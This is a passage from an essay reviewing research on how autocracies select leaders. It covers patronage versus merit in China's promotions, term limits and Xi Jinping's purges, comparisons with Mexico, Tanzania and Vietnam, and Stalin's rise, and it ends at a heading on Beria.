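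Su and Tao then split the period by top leader. The table gives the estimated change in an official's yearly chance of promotion, in percentage points, with approximate 95 per cent ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Top leader | Province growing one standard deviation faster | Having worked with the top leader |
|---|---|---|
| Deng Xiaoping | −0.7 (−3 to 1.5) | 2.8 (−5 to 10) |
| Jiang Zemin | −5.2 (−13 to 2) | 12.5 (0 to 25) |
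| Hu Jintao | 1.7 (−5 to 8) | 9.1 (1 to 17) |
| Xi Jinping | 1.8 (−5 to 8) | 11.2 (2 to 21) |

Under Xi, old colleagues of the leader clearly had an advantage. The finding that growth did not matter rests on much weaker evidence, because the range is wide enough to include an effect of 8 percentage points, which would nearly double an official's chances. Choi, Givens and MacDonald (2021) studied 1989 to 2018 and also found no effect of growth, and found that work ties helped only under Xi. But Sheng (2022) found that growth helped under Jiang, where Su and Tao's estimate is negative. Li Qiang's career fits the patronage account. He was Xi's chief of staff in Zhejiang, ran Shanghai during its harsh lockdown in 2022, and became premier the next year without having been a vice premier.

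Connections to Politburo members can hurt a candidate's chance of joining them. Tsinghua, China's most prestigious university, has produced more Politburo members than any other, but its graduates might have succeeded without connections. Fisman and colleagues therefore compared candidates from the same college or home town, some with a fellow graduate or townsman in the Politburo and some without. A shared home town reduced a candidate's chance of joining the Politburo by about 5 percentage points, or half, and a shared college reduced it by 9. The penalty came mostly from ties to junior members, who may have been blocking rivals within their own networks. It was largest under Mao, who often denounced factions.

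Su and Tao likewise found no benefit from sharing a birthplace or college with the top leader. Their results differ on work ties, which made no detectable difference in Fisman and colleagues' data. But Su and Tao studied who leaves a province for a better post, while Fisman and colleagues studied who moves from the Central Committee into the Politburo.

### Merit at the bottom, loyalty at the top?

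A leader in Beijing has little to fear from a county magistrate, however able. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, reasoned that the party could therefore reward performance in junior posts and loyalty in senior ones, getting growth without promoting dangerous rivals. Their data from 1999 to 2007 fit this theory, since performance improved the promotion chances of county leaders but not those of city or provincial leaders.

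In his doctoral thesis, *Essays in Chinese political economy* (2020), Michael Wiebe found no link between growth and promotion among leaders of prefectures, the tier between county and province, however he defined growth or promotion. Since published papers had reported such a link, he re-analysed five of them and found that the evidence for prefecture leaders did not hold under reasonable changes in method. One of the five was *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth* (Yao and Zhang, 2014), an early version of the tournament idea. It used the party's habit of moving officials between cities to separate a leader's effect on growth from the city's, and found that individual leaders do affect growth and that ability improved older leaders' chances of promotion. According to Su and Tao, the promotion result disappeared when Wiebe dropped two innocuous control variables.

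Landry and colleagues' result for counties did hold up. Su and Tao still doubt it, partly because the study counts an official as connected if his current superior appointed him, which is true of almost everyone by the end of the superior's term. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), a discussion of his work on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Wiebe agreed that the county evidence showed only a correlation. It is still the best evidence that the party promotes people for results. Landry's *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, an older study of mayors in the 1990s, also found that a city's growth had little effect on its mayor's career, which fits the idea that merit stops mattering for promotion above the county level.

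If so, Politburo members could still be unusually able, because county-level competition has already screened the pool they come from. Everyone who governs a province might be good enough that the remaining differences in growth are mostly luck. If half of all new officials are able, and an able official is 1.2 times as likely as anyone else to advance at each of five promotions, about 71 per cent of those who reach the top will be able. If the last two promotions instead favour the less able by the same margin, the figure falls to 55 per cent. Li, Liu and Yao make the related point that mistakes in promotion also accumulate up a hierarchy, since each committee can choose only among the people earlier committees let through.

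Many Chinese leaders also skipped part of the screening. Some came up through the Communist Youth League or as a senior official's secretary, and others had powerful parents. Su and Tao found that 44 per cent of provincial leaders with a work tie to the top leader had a university education, compared with 57 per cent of the rest. They take this as a hint that patrons avoid able people, but the gap may partly reflect age, because Deng's old comrades spent their youth fighting a civil war, when few Chinese went to university.

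Career incentives could have caused growth even if the party was bad at spotting talent, because competition for promotion makes officials work harder whether or not the most able are promoted. *The Mandarin Model of Growth* (Song and Xiong, 2024) uses an economic model to estimate that these incentives contributed half of China's growth before 2008. Su and Tao object that the party did not extend formal assessments to all levels until 1998 and did not standardize them until 2009, when the fastest growth was nearly over. But officials could have believed that growth mattered for promotion before the party formally assessed them on it.

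The party probably requires a minimum level of ability and then chooses among the people who meet it largely by connections. Someone who cannot run a county will rarely get to run a province, but the best administrator has no clear advantage over other competent ones.

### A ladder rewards what it measures

Even a party that wants to promote able people can judge them only on the information it has, much of which its officials control. *The Limits of Meritocracy* studies how Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy. Mayors who reported good results were more likely to be promoted, but a second measure of performance, which they could not manipulate, did not predict promotion. The study's explanation is that the government wanted to reward merit but underestimated how much its officials misreported. Economic figures have the same weakness, because the offices that compile them often answer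 to the leader being evaluated.

Targets can do harm even when officials report their results honestly. In Song and Xiong's model, incentives that had spurred growth led to short-sighted projects and heavy debts once local governments could borrow more freely after 2008.

The worst case on record is the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1960 campaign to industrialize China rapidly. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) asked whether the ambitions of provincial leaders could explain why some provinces suffered far more than others.

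They compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the Central Committee with those whose leaders were alternates, who could attend its meetings but not vote. Promotion to full membership would give an alternate much more power, status and privilege. Full members already had these, and almost none of them could expect to rise further, into the Politburo. If ambition drove officials to take too much grain, alternates should have taken more than full members did.

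After allowing for other differences, provinces under alternates handed over about 3 percentage points more of their harvest than provinces under full members. They also had about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen estimate that rank alone accounts for roughly 17 per cent of the excess death rate. Alternates and full members may have differed in other ways, such as in how secure they felt, and a full member could be just as ruthless. Li Jingquan, the party secretary of Sichuan, entered the Politburo in May 1958. His province went on to have one of the highest death tolls in the country, and he kept his seat until the Cultural Revolution.

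Few of these officials can have wanted anyone to starve, but they wanted promotion, and the way to get it was to send more grain. An official who held grain back to feed his province risked a charge of rightism, particularly after Mao turned on critics of the campaign in 1959. The promotion system favoured ordinary ambitious people who could put the deaths out of their minds. That is a more troubling flaw in how a party selects its leaders than letting a few cruel men through.

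### Ministers and governors in other autocracies

China may be unusual. In *Testing the "China Model" of Meritocratic Promotions*, Lee and Schuler (2020) compared the careers of cabinet ministers in democracies and autocracies. They distinguish technical competence, such as expertise in a ministry's work, from political competence, the skill of winning allies and followers. An autocrat has little reason to fear an expert on tax law, but a minister with his own following could replace him. Lee and Schuler found that autocracies tend to reward technical competence and hold back the politically gifted, while democracies put more weight on political skill.

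This helps reconcile the models of disloyal advisers with the many engineers and economists in authoritarian cabinets. It also makes the choice of a successor more puzzling, because the top job needs the political skill that autocrats suppress in their ministers. A minister who has that skill must keep a low profile, as a cautious heir would.

In Russia, the president chose the regional governors from 2005 to 2012. Reuter and Robertson (2012), in *Subnational Appointments in Authoritarian Regimes*, found that he tended to keep those who delivered votes for the ruling party, United Russia, and that economic growth made little difference. Russia's leaders needed convincing election victories. Much of the work of producing them consists of pressuring state employees to vote and pressuring local media, so rewarding it probably favours officials with few scruples about this. United Russia is also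 a much weaker party than China's. The president's staff chose the governors, so this is evidence about choice by the incumbent as much as about promotion through a party.

The trade-off between loyalty and competence is sharpest in armies, because an able general commands troops he could use against the ruler. Su and Tao cite Mattingly (2024), who studied the careers of Chinese military officers and found some evidence that loyalty comes at the expense of competence.

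### Is China a political meritocracy?

The philosopher Daniel Bell gives the best-known defence of the Chinese system in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that governing a vast country takes intelligence, social skill and virtue, that voters are poor judges of these qualities, and that decades of testing in lower posts can identify them better. Bell wants elections in villages, experiments at the middle levels and meritocracy at the top. He admits that China falls well short of this ideal in practice.

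Bell's strongest evidence is China's growth and its enormous reduction in poverty. He also points to how carefully the party can choose officials. Li Yuanchao, then head of the Organization Department, told Bell how the department had picked its own secretary-general. After a round of nominations, more than ten candidates took a written exam, and five were then interviewed in front of the staff who would work for the winner. Inspectors looked into the finalists' records and character, and twelve ministers voted. Few democracies choose a senior official with such care. But this was an administrative post in the department that runs the selection system, and the account comes from that department's head.

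Minxin Pei, a political scientist, thinks China's meritocracy is largely a myth. In a 2012 article, *The Myth of Chinese Meritocracy*, he looked at the 250 members of the party's provincial standing committees. Sixty claimed to have doctorates, but only ten of them had finished before they entered government. The rest would have had to earn theirs part-time while holding demanding jobs. For *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016), Pei collected 260 corruption cases, in many of which officials had sold posts to their subordinates. An official who has bought a post needs to recover the money, which gives him a reason to take bribes and sell posts himself. We can't tell from Pei's cases how common this is, because they include only people the party decided to punish.

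A study of land sales supports Pei with better data. Chen and Kung (2019) identified firms with ties to the relatives of Politburo members, known as princelings, and found that they bought land from local governments at less than half the usual price. Provincial party secretaries who granted these discounts were more likely to be promoted, and the larger the discount, the better their chances. Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, found that nearly a third of the 1.2 million records in the data were duplicates. After removing them, Manso still found a discount of 55 per cent compared with land sold nearby. The discount shrank by about 14 percentage points after Xi's campaign against corruption began.

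Officials also favor candidates with relatives in government when nothing is at stake. *The Logic of Authoritarian Political Selection*, as summarized by PoliSciData, reports a survey experiment in which more than 300 Chinese officials chose between candidates for office. Having such relatives raised a candidate's chances by more than 20 percentage points, regardless of competence or loyalty.

Bell is right that people who have spent thirty years in government know how to govern, unlike many heirs and coup leaders. Pei has stronger evidence than Bell on how the party chooses among them. Neither shows that the system finds good people, though Bell hopes it could. He suggests giving more weight to the judgement of colleagues, who see an official up close for years and are hard to fool.

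### What colleagues can and cannot learn

The party already asks an official's colleagues about his virtue, but the standard form counts political steadfastness, respect for the party's chain of command and adherence to principles as virtue, along with moral qualities. A reliably obedient official could score well on most of these. His colleagues may also rate him highly because they hope for favours or fear revenge, which is one reason to distrust a system in which 99 per cent of officials pass.

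Colleagues do learn a lot about each other informally. After ten years of working together, they will know who drinks, who takes bribes, who loses his temper and who takes credit for other people's work. A long career also gives officials many chances to abuse power. A county party secretary may govern half a million people with few local checks on him. By the time he is a candidate for the Politburo, he has decided many times whether to knock down a neighbourhood or lock up a man who complained about it. Those decisions leave a record of how he uses power, which an heir raised in a palace does not have.

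The people he harmed do not fill in the form, though, and his superiors may not mind. Laiwu gave its township leaders up to 40 points for how they handled petitions, the same maximum as for environmental protection. An official can keep complaints down by solving people's problems or by detaining the people who complain, and his superiors may not be able to tell which he did. Bo Xilai became party secretary of Chongqing in 2007 and ran a campaign against organized crime. Detainees and a defence lawyer said the police tortured them during the campaign. Bo had a seat in the Politburo throughout, and several of its most senior members visited the city to praise his work. The party removed him in 2012, after his police chief fled to an American consulate with evidence that Bo's wife had murdered a British businessman.

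Long careers probably do weed out people who are both cruel and impulsive, because they eventually insult a patron or cause a scandal. Such careers are much less likely to stop a cruel man who is patient, treats his equals well, and harms only people who do not matter to his career. He may even have an advantage over kinder rivals when a promotion depends on doing something ugly.

Political views are even easier to hide. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet party under Leonid Brezhnev, whose ghost-written memoirs he praised in public. He had run a large region for eight years and sat in the Politburo for more than four when his colleagues unanimously chose him as leader in 1985. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, nominated him and reportedly assured the others that Gorbachev had a nice smile but iron teeth. Within six years Gorbachev had ended the party's monopoly on power and largely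 declined to use force to save it. He had not planned this in advance, since his views grew more radical in office. But in the winter before his election he had privately agreed with Eduard Shevardnadze, his future foreign minister, that the whole system was rotten, and the men who voted for him did not know he thought so.

Xi surprised people in the opposite direction. His father had been a noted economic reformer and a victim of Mao's purges, and in 2012 many observers in China and abroad expected the son to be a cautious liberalizer. In 1997, when the party congress elected 151 alternate members of the Central Committee, Xi had received the fewest votes of them all, most likely because delegates resented the privileged children of party leaders. The vote was little guide to how he would use power, and it did not hold him back for long.

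A professor who knew Xi when they were young, and who grew up among the same elite families, seems to have judged him better. The American embassy in Beijing sent his account to Washington in 2009. He said Xi had responded to his father's disgrace by becoming redder than anyone else, had aimed for the top from early on, and cared little for money. He also thought power might corrupt Xi. The professor had left for the United States years before, so he had no hope of promotion from Xi and no reason to fear speaking frankly.

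## Do term limits and retirement norms keep strongmen out?

Limiting a leader's time in office reduces the harm from choosing badly. The men who chose Xi Jinping in 2012 expected him to retire after ten years, so they did not need to judge his character perfectly. But in March 2018 China's legislature abolished presidential term limits by 2,958 votes to 2, and Xi is now widely expected to begin a fourth term as party leader in 2027.

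### What a deadline does to the contest

A written term limit or an unwritten norm of retiring at a certain age makes the top job less valuable. Someone who can hold power for ten years has less to gain than someone who can hold it for life, so he has less reason to risk prison, or to imprison others, to get it.

A term limit also gives rivals a reason to wait. Suppose six people have an equal chance of becoming leader at the next handover, five years away, and one of them could try to seize power today with a 10 per cent chance of success. If he would have to step down after ten years in office either way, he does better to wait, because his chance at the handover is about 17 per cent and he avoids the risk of prison if the plot fails. Now suppose the leader can stay until he dies in 25 years, when all six will be too old to replace him. Waiting is then worthless, and a bold rival may be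 tempted to try the plot. A term limit therefore reduces the advantage that ruthless people have over patient ones.

Regular handovers also give people outside the leader's circle a chance. An official who is out of favour under a ten-year leader can hope to do better under the next one, whereas a ruler who stays for thirty years can fill the senior posts with his own followers several times over. More handovers mean more chances of picking a terrible leader, but he has less time to do harm if he really has to leave.

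Ma (2015), in *Term Limits and Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argues that a fixed term and a successor named in advance commit the ruler to sharing power, and help other members of the elite act together if he breaks the bargain. When a leader takes a little more power each year, as in Svolik's account, his colleagues may never agree on when to resist. A fixed term gives them a clear point at which to do so if he stays in office after it ends.

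Even with a term limit, the elite still need the means to remove a leader. Meng argues that a rule binds a dictator only if it shifts real power to other people. Ma finds that rulers usually adopt term limits when power is fairly evenly balanced among the elite. So a limit is easiest to introduce when the leader is weak, and likely to fail once a leader becomes strong, when others need it most.

### China's handovers

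After the chaos of Mao's last decade, Deng Xiaoping and other reformers tried to stop leaders from serving for life. Lin (2004) describes their main tools as age limits and term limits for party and state officials. The 1982 constitution limited the president and premier to two consecutive five-year terms. It set no limit for the party's general secretary or the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who commands the army, though these posts carry far more power than the presidency.

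Deng himself was never president or general secretary. He ruled as chairman of the military commission and later without any major office. He and other elderly revolutionaries forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. According to The Diplomat's *The End of Senior Politics in China* (2022), Deng also considered removing the next general secretary, Jiang Zemin, because he doubted Jiang's commitment to economic reform. Other elders stopped him. One of them, Bo Yibo, reportedly told Deng that he had already brought down three leaders and could not keep doing so.

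Deng chose Hu Jintao to follow Jiang. Hu joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 1992, ten years before he became general secretary, and the party later prepared Xi in much the same way. *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* (Czin 2025) explains which combination of posts used to identify an heir. No one has held that combination since Xi took over.

| Step towards the top | Hu Jintao | Xi Jinping | Since 2012 |
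|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the Standing Committee | 1992 | 2007 | Several people, but no acknowledged heir |
| Became vice president | 1998 | 2008 | No one with a seat on the Standing Committee |
| Became a vice-chairman of the military commission | 1999 | 2010 | No civilian |
| Became general secretary | 2002 | 2012 | |

The party also developed retirement ages. *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress* (Wu 2025) dates the best-known one to the 2002 party congress. From then on, national leaders aged 67 or younger at the time of a congress could stay or move up, and those 68 or older were expected to retire. Provincial leaders had lower limits. These limits were customs, and leaders could use them against rivals. In 1997 Jiang reportedly used an age limit of 70 to retire a rival, Qiao Shi, while staying on himself at 71. The new limit in 2002 covered another rival, Li Ruihuan,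 who had just turned 68.

Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 and the presidency in 2003, but he kept the military commission until 2004. Hu Jintao, by contrast, handed over all three posts within a few months in 2012 and 2013. Yet Jiang, who had held no office for eight years, had more say than Hu over the new leadership. According to *Political Factions and Spicy Ginger*, Jiang placed protégés in six of the seven seats on the Standing Committee, while Hu placed only one follower.

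The retirement age then helped Xi, who was not due to retire under it until 2022. In 2017 five of the seven members of the Standing Committee were too old to stay, including most of those linked to Jiang, and Xi led the selection of their replacements. He promoted no one who looked like an heir. Sun Zhengcai, whom many observers had considered a possible successor, had lost his post in a corruption case that summer.

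The legislature abolished the presidential term limit the next spring. In 2022 Xi was 69 and should have retired under the age rule, but he took a third term as general secretary. According to Wu, the party applied the rule to others as it suited Xi. General Zhang Youxia stayed in the Politburo at 72 and the diplomat Wang Yi at 69, while Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67 and young enough to stay, had to retire.

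### Did China ever have real rules?

After the leadership handover of 2002, many scholars thought China had solved the problem of succession. Nathan (2003), in *Authoritarian Resilience*, argued that the regime had lasted partly because norms increasingly governed its succession politics. According to Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, mandatory retirement and regular meetings of party bodies to prevent another Mao, and the system's most important achievement was peaceful succession. She argues that Xi is dismantling this system and returning China to personal dictatorship.

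Joseph Fewsmith thinks the rules were never strong, and he debates the question with Nathan in *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*. The case for Fewsmith's view is that the most powerful posts had no written term limit, leaders changed the age limit when they wanted to remove someone, and each handover depended on a retired leader who was still powerful. Deng had picked Hu, and Jiang had shaped the team around Xi. Two handovers are also very little evidence of a norm.

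Xi met almost no visible resistance when he broke the rules in 2018 and 2022. Fewsmith's reading explains this better, because breaking strong rules should have hurt him politically. Shirk is still right that the rules affected thousands of lesser officials, who planned their careers around them and retired at the age limit. China's retirement rules seem to have worked for everyone except a leader strong enough to ignore them.

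Evidence from outside China supports the idea that retired leaders were the real constraint. In *When Can Dictators Go It Alone?*, Leber, Carothers and Reichert (2023) compiled data on leadership transitions in autocracies and found that a new leader is less likely to overturn power-sharing arrangements when the outgoing generation can still supervise him.

Another group of political scientists tested this using 127 autocratic regimes between 1950 and 2019. They measured a leader's power by how often publications in Google's book collection mentioned him each year, compared with the most-mentioned other politician in his country who was not a former leader. They then looked at how this score changed when the leader's most powerful predecessor died. Because they compared each leader with himself before and after the death, lasting differences between countries or personalities could not have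 produced the result. About 72 per cent of the predecessors died of natural illness, and the result held when the researchers used only natural deaths.

A living predecessor of average strength reduced the leader's power by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation in the first year and about 25 per cent over five years. The effect is modest, and publicity is only a rough guide to power. It was strongest in party regimes and close to zero in personalist ones. Retired leaders seemed to constrain their successors mainly through appointments. When the predecessor's power was one standard deviation higher, the share of ministers whom the current leader had himself brought into the cabinet was 6.6 percentage points lower. There was no consistent effect on elections or on competition between parties.

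These results suggest that strict term limits may weaken themselves over time. A leader who obeys the rules and shares power does not build the personal following he would need to restrain his successor. Hu Jintao, who gave up all his posts on time, was in a poor position to stop Xi. Living predecessors are evidently not enough to restrain a leader if they are too old or too weak to organize anyone. Hu and Jiang were both alive when Xi abolished the presidential limit in 2018, but Jiang was 91, and Xi had spent years breaking up the networks of retired leaders.

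### Purges after the rules broke

Xi carefully chose the Central Committee that the party congress elected in 2022. According to Wu, he headed the selection group himself and put political reliability first. In July 2021 the party sent out 45 teams to assess candidates. Each team in the provinces interviewed more than 1,400 people on average, and the military commission sent eight more teams to inspect the armed forces.

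The results were poor even by Xi's own standard. By October 2025 the party had confirmed purging 30 of the committee's 376 full and alternate members, or 8 per cent. At the same stage of Xi's first term, the figure was 4.8 per cent, even though his predecessors had largely chosen that committee. Xi's foreign minister, Qin Gang, lost his post in 2023, only months after his promotion. The purges hit the armed forces hardest. Just before the committee met in October 2025, the party purged nine senior generals, accusing them of disloyalty among other things. Chen (2026), in *China's Fourth Plenum 2025*, counted 27 of the committee's 42 military members absent from that meeting.

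In August 2025 Czin observed that Xi readily discarded people he had promoted since becoming leader but had left alone those he had known for decades. Czin suggested that losses among these older associates would be a better sign that Xi was in trouble than the removal of newer appointees. One such associate was Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, whose father had served alongside Xi's father in the civil war. In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang, and in September the party expelled him and another top general, Liu Zhenli. *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (CNA, 2026) reports that the official account mentioned "exceptionally large sums of money". *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the allegations also included disloyalty.

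Xi does not seem to have lost authority as a result. The Central Committee held its fifth plenum, or full meeting, from 26 to 29 October 2026. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) lists 162 full members and 117 alternates as attending, so about a quarter of the people elected in 2022 were missing. The meeting confirmed that 33 people had been expelled, which Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026) describes as a record. They included Zhang and another former Politburo member, Ma Xingrui.

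The military commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Zhang also helps run the body that investigates officers, and the plenum promoted him to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

Party officials say the campaign has removed corruption and "serious hidden dangers", and some of the corruption is surely real. Chen Gang, the scholar who counted the absent generals, estimated that the party had expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members. He told the Straits Times that the expelled members had won their seats after ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which shows how serious the problem remains (Loo 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). Their expulsion also shows how little such vetting can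 reveal, or how much a ruler's idea of loyalty can change after he has chosen someone.

Wu offers an explanation that has more to do with term limits. Officials who miss a promotion can blame the rule if everyone must retire at 68, but if the leader decides who stays, they can blame him, and he knows it. Zhang Youxia and Wang Yi both stayed past retirement age and blocked the officials below them, and Wu points out that the army and the foreign ministry then had some of the worst purges. The theory fits these cases, but Wu proposed it after seeing where the purges had happened. The army also buys expensive equipment in secret, which would make it a likely place for corruption under any retirement rule.

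Xi will be 74 at the next party congress, due in the second half of 2027, and would be 79 by the end of a fourth term. If the former age limit still applied, Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice premier, would be the only current member of the Standing Committee young enough to stay. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) quotes the China scholar Xulio Ríos, who names Ding as someone to watch but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. The article also cites researchers at the Asia Society, who attribute Xi's delay in naming a successor to what amounts to the crown prince problem.

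A sensible candidate might not want Xi to name him as successor early. Czin points out that every heir apparent in the history of the People's Republic except Hu and Xi has ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalized.

### Mexico, Tanzania and Vietnam

Mexico's ban on re-election lasted much longer. It was a central demand of the revolution that began in 1910 against Porfirio Díaz, who had dominated the country for more than three decades. A former president, Álvaro Obregón, had the constitution changed so that he could run again, and won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, founded the ruling party the next year to manage the rivalry among the revolution's surviving leaders. Calles then ran the country through three weak presidents until the next one, Lázaro Cárdenas, exiled him to the United States in 1936.

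The limit survived because each new president took control of appointments and patronage from his predecessor. Ambitious politicians also knew that they or their patrons would have another chance at the presidency within six years. When President Miguel Alemán considered staying for a second term around 1950, Cárdenas rallied discontented party members behind a different candidate. Alemán backed down and chose a compromise successor.

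The Mexican system stopped presidents from ruling for life, but it did little to keep brutal men out of the office. In October 1968, soldiers and gunmen working for the government fired on a student demonstration in the Tlatelolco district of Mexico City and killed scores of people, perhaps hundreds. President Gustavo Díaz Ordaz chose Luis Echeverría, his interior minister at the time of the shooting, as the next president. During Echeverría's term, which ended on schedule in 1976, security forces tortured and killed suspected leftists.

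In Tanzania, too, presidents have respected the two-term limit since Julius Nyerere retired. Nyerere kept some influence over his successor, partly through loyal officers he had left in the army and security services. When President John Magufuli died in 2021, the vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took over as the constitution required. In the election of October 2025 the authorities kept her main rivals off the ballot, and officials credited her with about 98 per cent of the vote. Security forces reportedly killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. The rules settled when presidents left and who replaced them, but did not restrain what presidents did in office.

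Vietnam is a closer comparison to China, because a communist party chooses the leader there too. The party's charter limits the general secretary to two consecutive terms, and the party traditionally gave the posts of general secretary, president, prime minister and head of the legislature to four different people. In 2021 it made an exception for Nguyễn Phú Trọng, who began a third term as general secretary at 76, reportedly after the leadership failed to agree on his preferred successor.

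While Trọng stayed on, his anti-corruption campaign brought down two presidents and the head of the legislature. Tô Lâm ran the Ministry of Public Security, which carried out many of the investigations, and became president himself in May 2024. Trọng died that July, and Lâm became general secretary within weeks. He held both posts for a few months, and in January 2026 a party congress gave him a full term as general secretary. The party might have chosen Lâm anyway, but the exception postponed the succession and gave him, as head of the police, three more years in which possible rivals could be forced out.

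### A limit lasts until someone breaks it

Leaders often try to escape term limits. The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and several colleagues studied presidents around the world from 2000 onwards and found that at least a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay. Most used apparently legal means, such as amending the constitution or persuading a court to reinterpret it. This makes a clear deadline less useful, because colleagues who would have resisted an open breach must instead decide whether to resist a vote in parliament. A ruler can also leave office without giving up power. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008 while Dmitry Medvedev served one term as president, and in 2020 Russia amended its constitution so that Putin's earlier terms no longer counted towards the limit.

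When attempts failed, popular resistance usually mattered more than the courts. In Burkina Faso in 2014, crowds set fire to the parliament building on the day it was due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled the country after 27 years in power. The survey includes democracies, where resistance is easier, so it may understate how often autocrats try to stay and succeed. It also leaves out rulers like Xi, whose most important post never had a written limit.

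A term limit removes leaders who respect it and leaders who are too weak to break it. Leaders who are willing and able to break it stay in office, and the regular handovers stop. The longer a limit has been in place, the greater the chance that such a leader has taken office. Suppose one in five new leaders would break the limit and get away with it. The chance that at least one of the next five would do so is 67 per cent.

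A leader who stays past the usual limit is not necessarily cruel. He may sincerely believe the country needs him, and Trọng seems to have stayed partly because his colleagues could not agree on anyone else. But such a leader has shown he can override his colleagues on the matter they care about most, and he has many more years to replace them with people who depend on him.

The type of regime that brings a leader to power is therefore a weak guide to how he will rule ten years later. In 2012, a forecaster who knew only that China was a party regime with two orderly handovers would have expected a new general secretary in 2022, and would probably have expected a committee to keep limiting whoever held the post. Xi reached office through the most institutionalized process China had ever had, and by 2018 he had the votes to abolish the presidential term limit.

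## Do purges and succession struggles favour the ruthless?

Once a leader is strong enough to break the rules of succession, his rivals may have to fight for the right to replace him. The winner then has to decide what to do with the loser. A loser who is allowed to live may gather new supporters and try again. Killing him makes the winner safer for a while, but it shows everyone how the winner treats people he defeats. Egorov and Sonin analyse this choice in *The Killing Game* (2015).

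### Why one killing leads to another

In their model, a ruler and a challenger fight for the throne, and the winner either executes or spares the loser. A loser who survives will challenge the winner again. As with repression in their later model, executing the loser gives the winner a quiet period, but also a reputation that makes it unsafe for any later victor to spare him.

A ruler who has killed once has little reason to spare later rivals, because he can expect no mercy from them if he loses. Whoever defeats him kills him out of fear and is then in the same position. A single execution can therefore lead to many more, even if none of the later winners enjoys killing.

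A simplified version with invented numbers shows how sparing rivals and killing them can each be self-sustaining. Suppose every fight is even, killing a rival guarantees one more term without a fight, and each man has a one in ten chance of dying naturally between terms. A man who has just won wants to rule for as many terms as possible, including the current one.

| What other winners do | Terms he can expect if he spares the loser | Terms he can expect if he kills him |
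|---|---|---|
| Spare anyone who has never killed | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Kill every loser | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The same ambitious man would spare his rival in the first country and kill him in the second. The second country also can't easily become like the first, because a winner who starts showing mercy takes a serious risk and has no assurance that anyone will spare him in turn.

Egorov and Sonin compare Venezuela with the Ottoman Empire. Between 1830 and 1964, former rulers of Venezuela returned to power 14 times, and no one executed a deposed leader for political reasons. José Antonio Páez, the first president, led a failed revolt against one of his successors, who imprisoned him and sent him into exile. Páez came back and ruled again from 1861. Ottoman sultans, by contrast, had their brothers strangled. Mehmed III had 19 brothers killed when he took the throne in 1595.

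Inheritance made killing rivals more worthwhile for the sultans. Only men of the dynasty could rule, so a sultan could kill every serious rival in one night. A Venezuelan general who killed his predecessor would still have faced all the other generals. Venezuelan rulers' mercy towards their predecessors did little to protect other opponents. Juan Vicente Gómez, who ruled until 1935, let the president he had overthrown live in exile, while his jailers tortured less important opponents.

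### Stalin, 1922 to 1938

The Bolsheviks had no settled way to replace Lenin. In April 1922 the party made Stalin general secretary, which put him in charge of the staff who assigned officials to posts across the country. Lenin had his first stroke the next month and died in January 1924. The obvious successor was Lev Trotsky, who had led the Red Army to victory in the civil war. Two other leaders, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, feared Trotsky more than they feared Stalin and joined Stalin against him.

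Historians used to explain Stalin's victory mainly by his control of appointments. He put his supporters in charge of provincial party committees, the committees sent delegates to party congresses, and the delegates voted for Stalin's side. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, draws on newer research to question this account. Local parties still elected their own delegates, and it is hard to believe that so many delegates supported Stalin just because they owed him their jobs.

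Torigian puts more weight on Trotsky's past and on Stalin's control of documents and meetings. Trotsky had joined the Bolsheviks only in 1917, after years of quarrelling with Lenin, and Stalin's allies searched Lenin's archive for his harshest remarks about Trotsky. From 1923 to 1925 they settled important questions in a small group before the Politburo met, so that Trotsky could not influence the decisions. A text attributed to Lenin called for Stalin's removal as general secretary. At the 1924 congress Stalin had each delegation discuss it separately, which kept it out of the open debate. The political police also pressured Trotsky's supporters.

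This weakens the idea that Stalin traded jobs for votes, but his post still helped him a great deal. It gave him influence over agendas and files and let him transfer officials who caused trouble.

Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925. Zinoviev and Kamenev then turned against Stalin, who defeated them that December with the help of Nikolai Bukharin. Stalin told the party congress that he had resisted their demands to expel Trotsky because expelling leaders was infectious and might leave the party with none. Egorov and Sonin later modelled much the same argument. By the end of 1927 the party had expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1929 Stalin deported Trotsky and removed Bukharin from the Politburo.

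No one executed the losers of these struggles at the time. Zinoviev and Kamenev confessed their errors and were back in the party in 1928. To win in the 1920s, Stalin needed patience, a good memory for grudges and a willingness to drop his allies. He could pass for the moderate of the group, and his colleagues might well have thought someone else more likely to become a murderer.

Stalin had his rivals killed after he had won the succession struggle. He had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. Of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the Central Committee in 1934, the police arrested and shot 98.

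### Beria, Malenkov and Khrushchev

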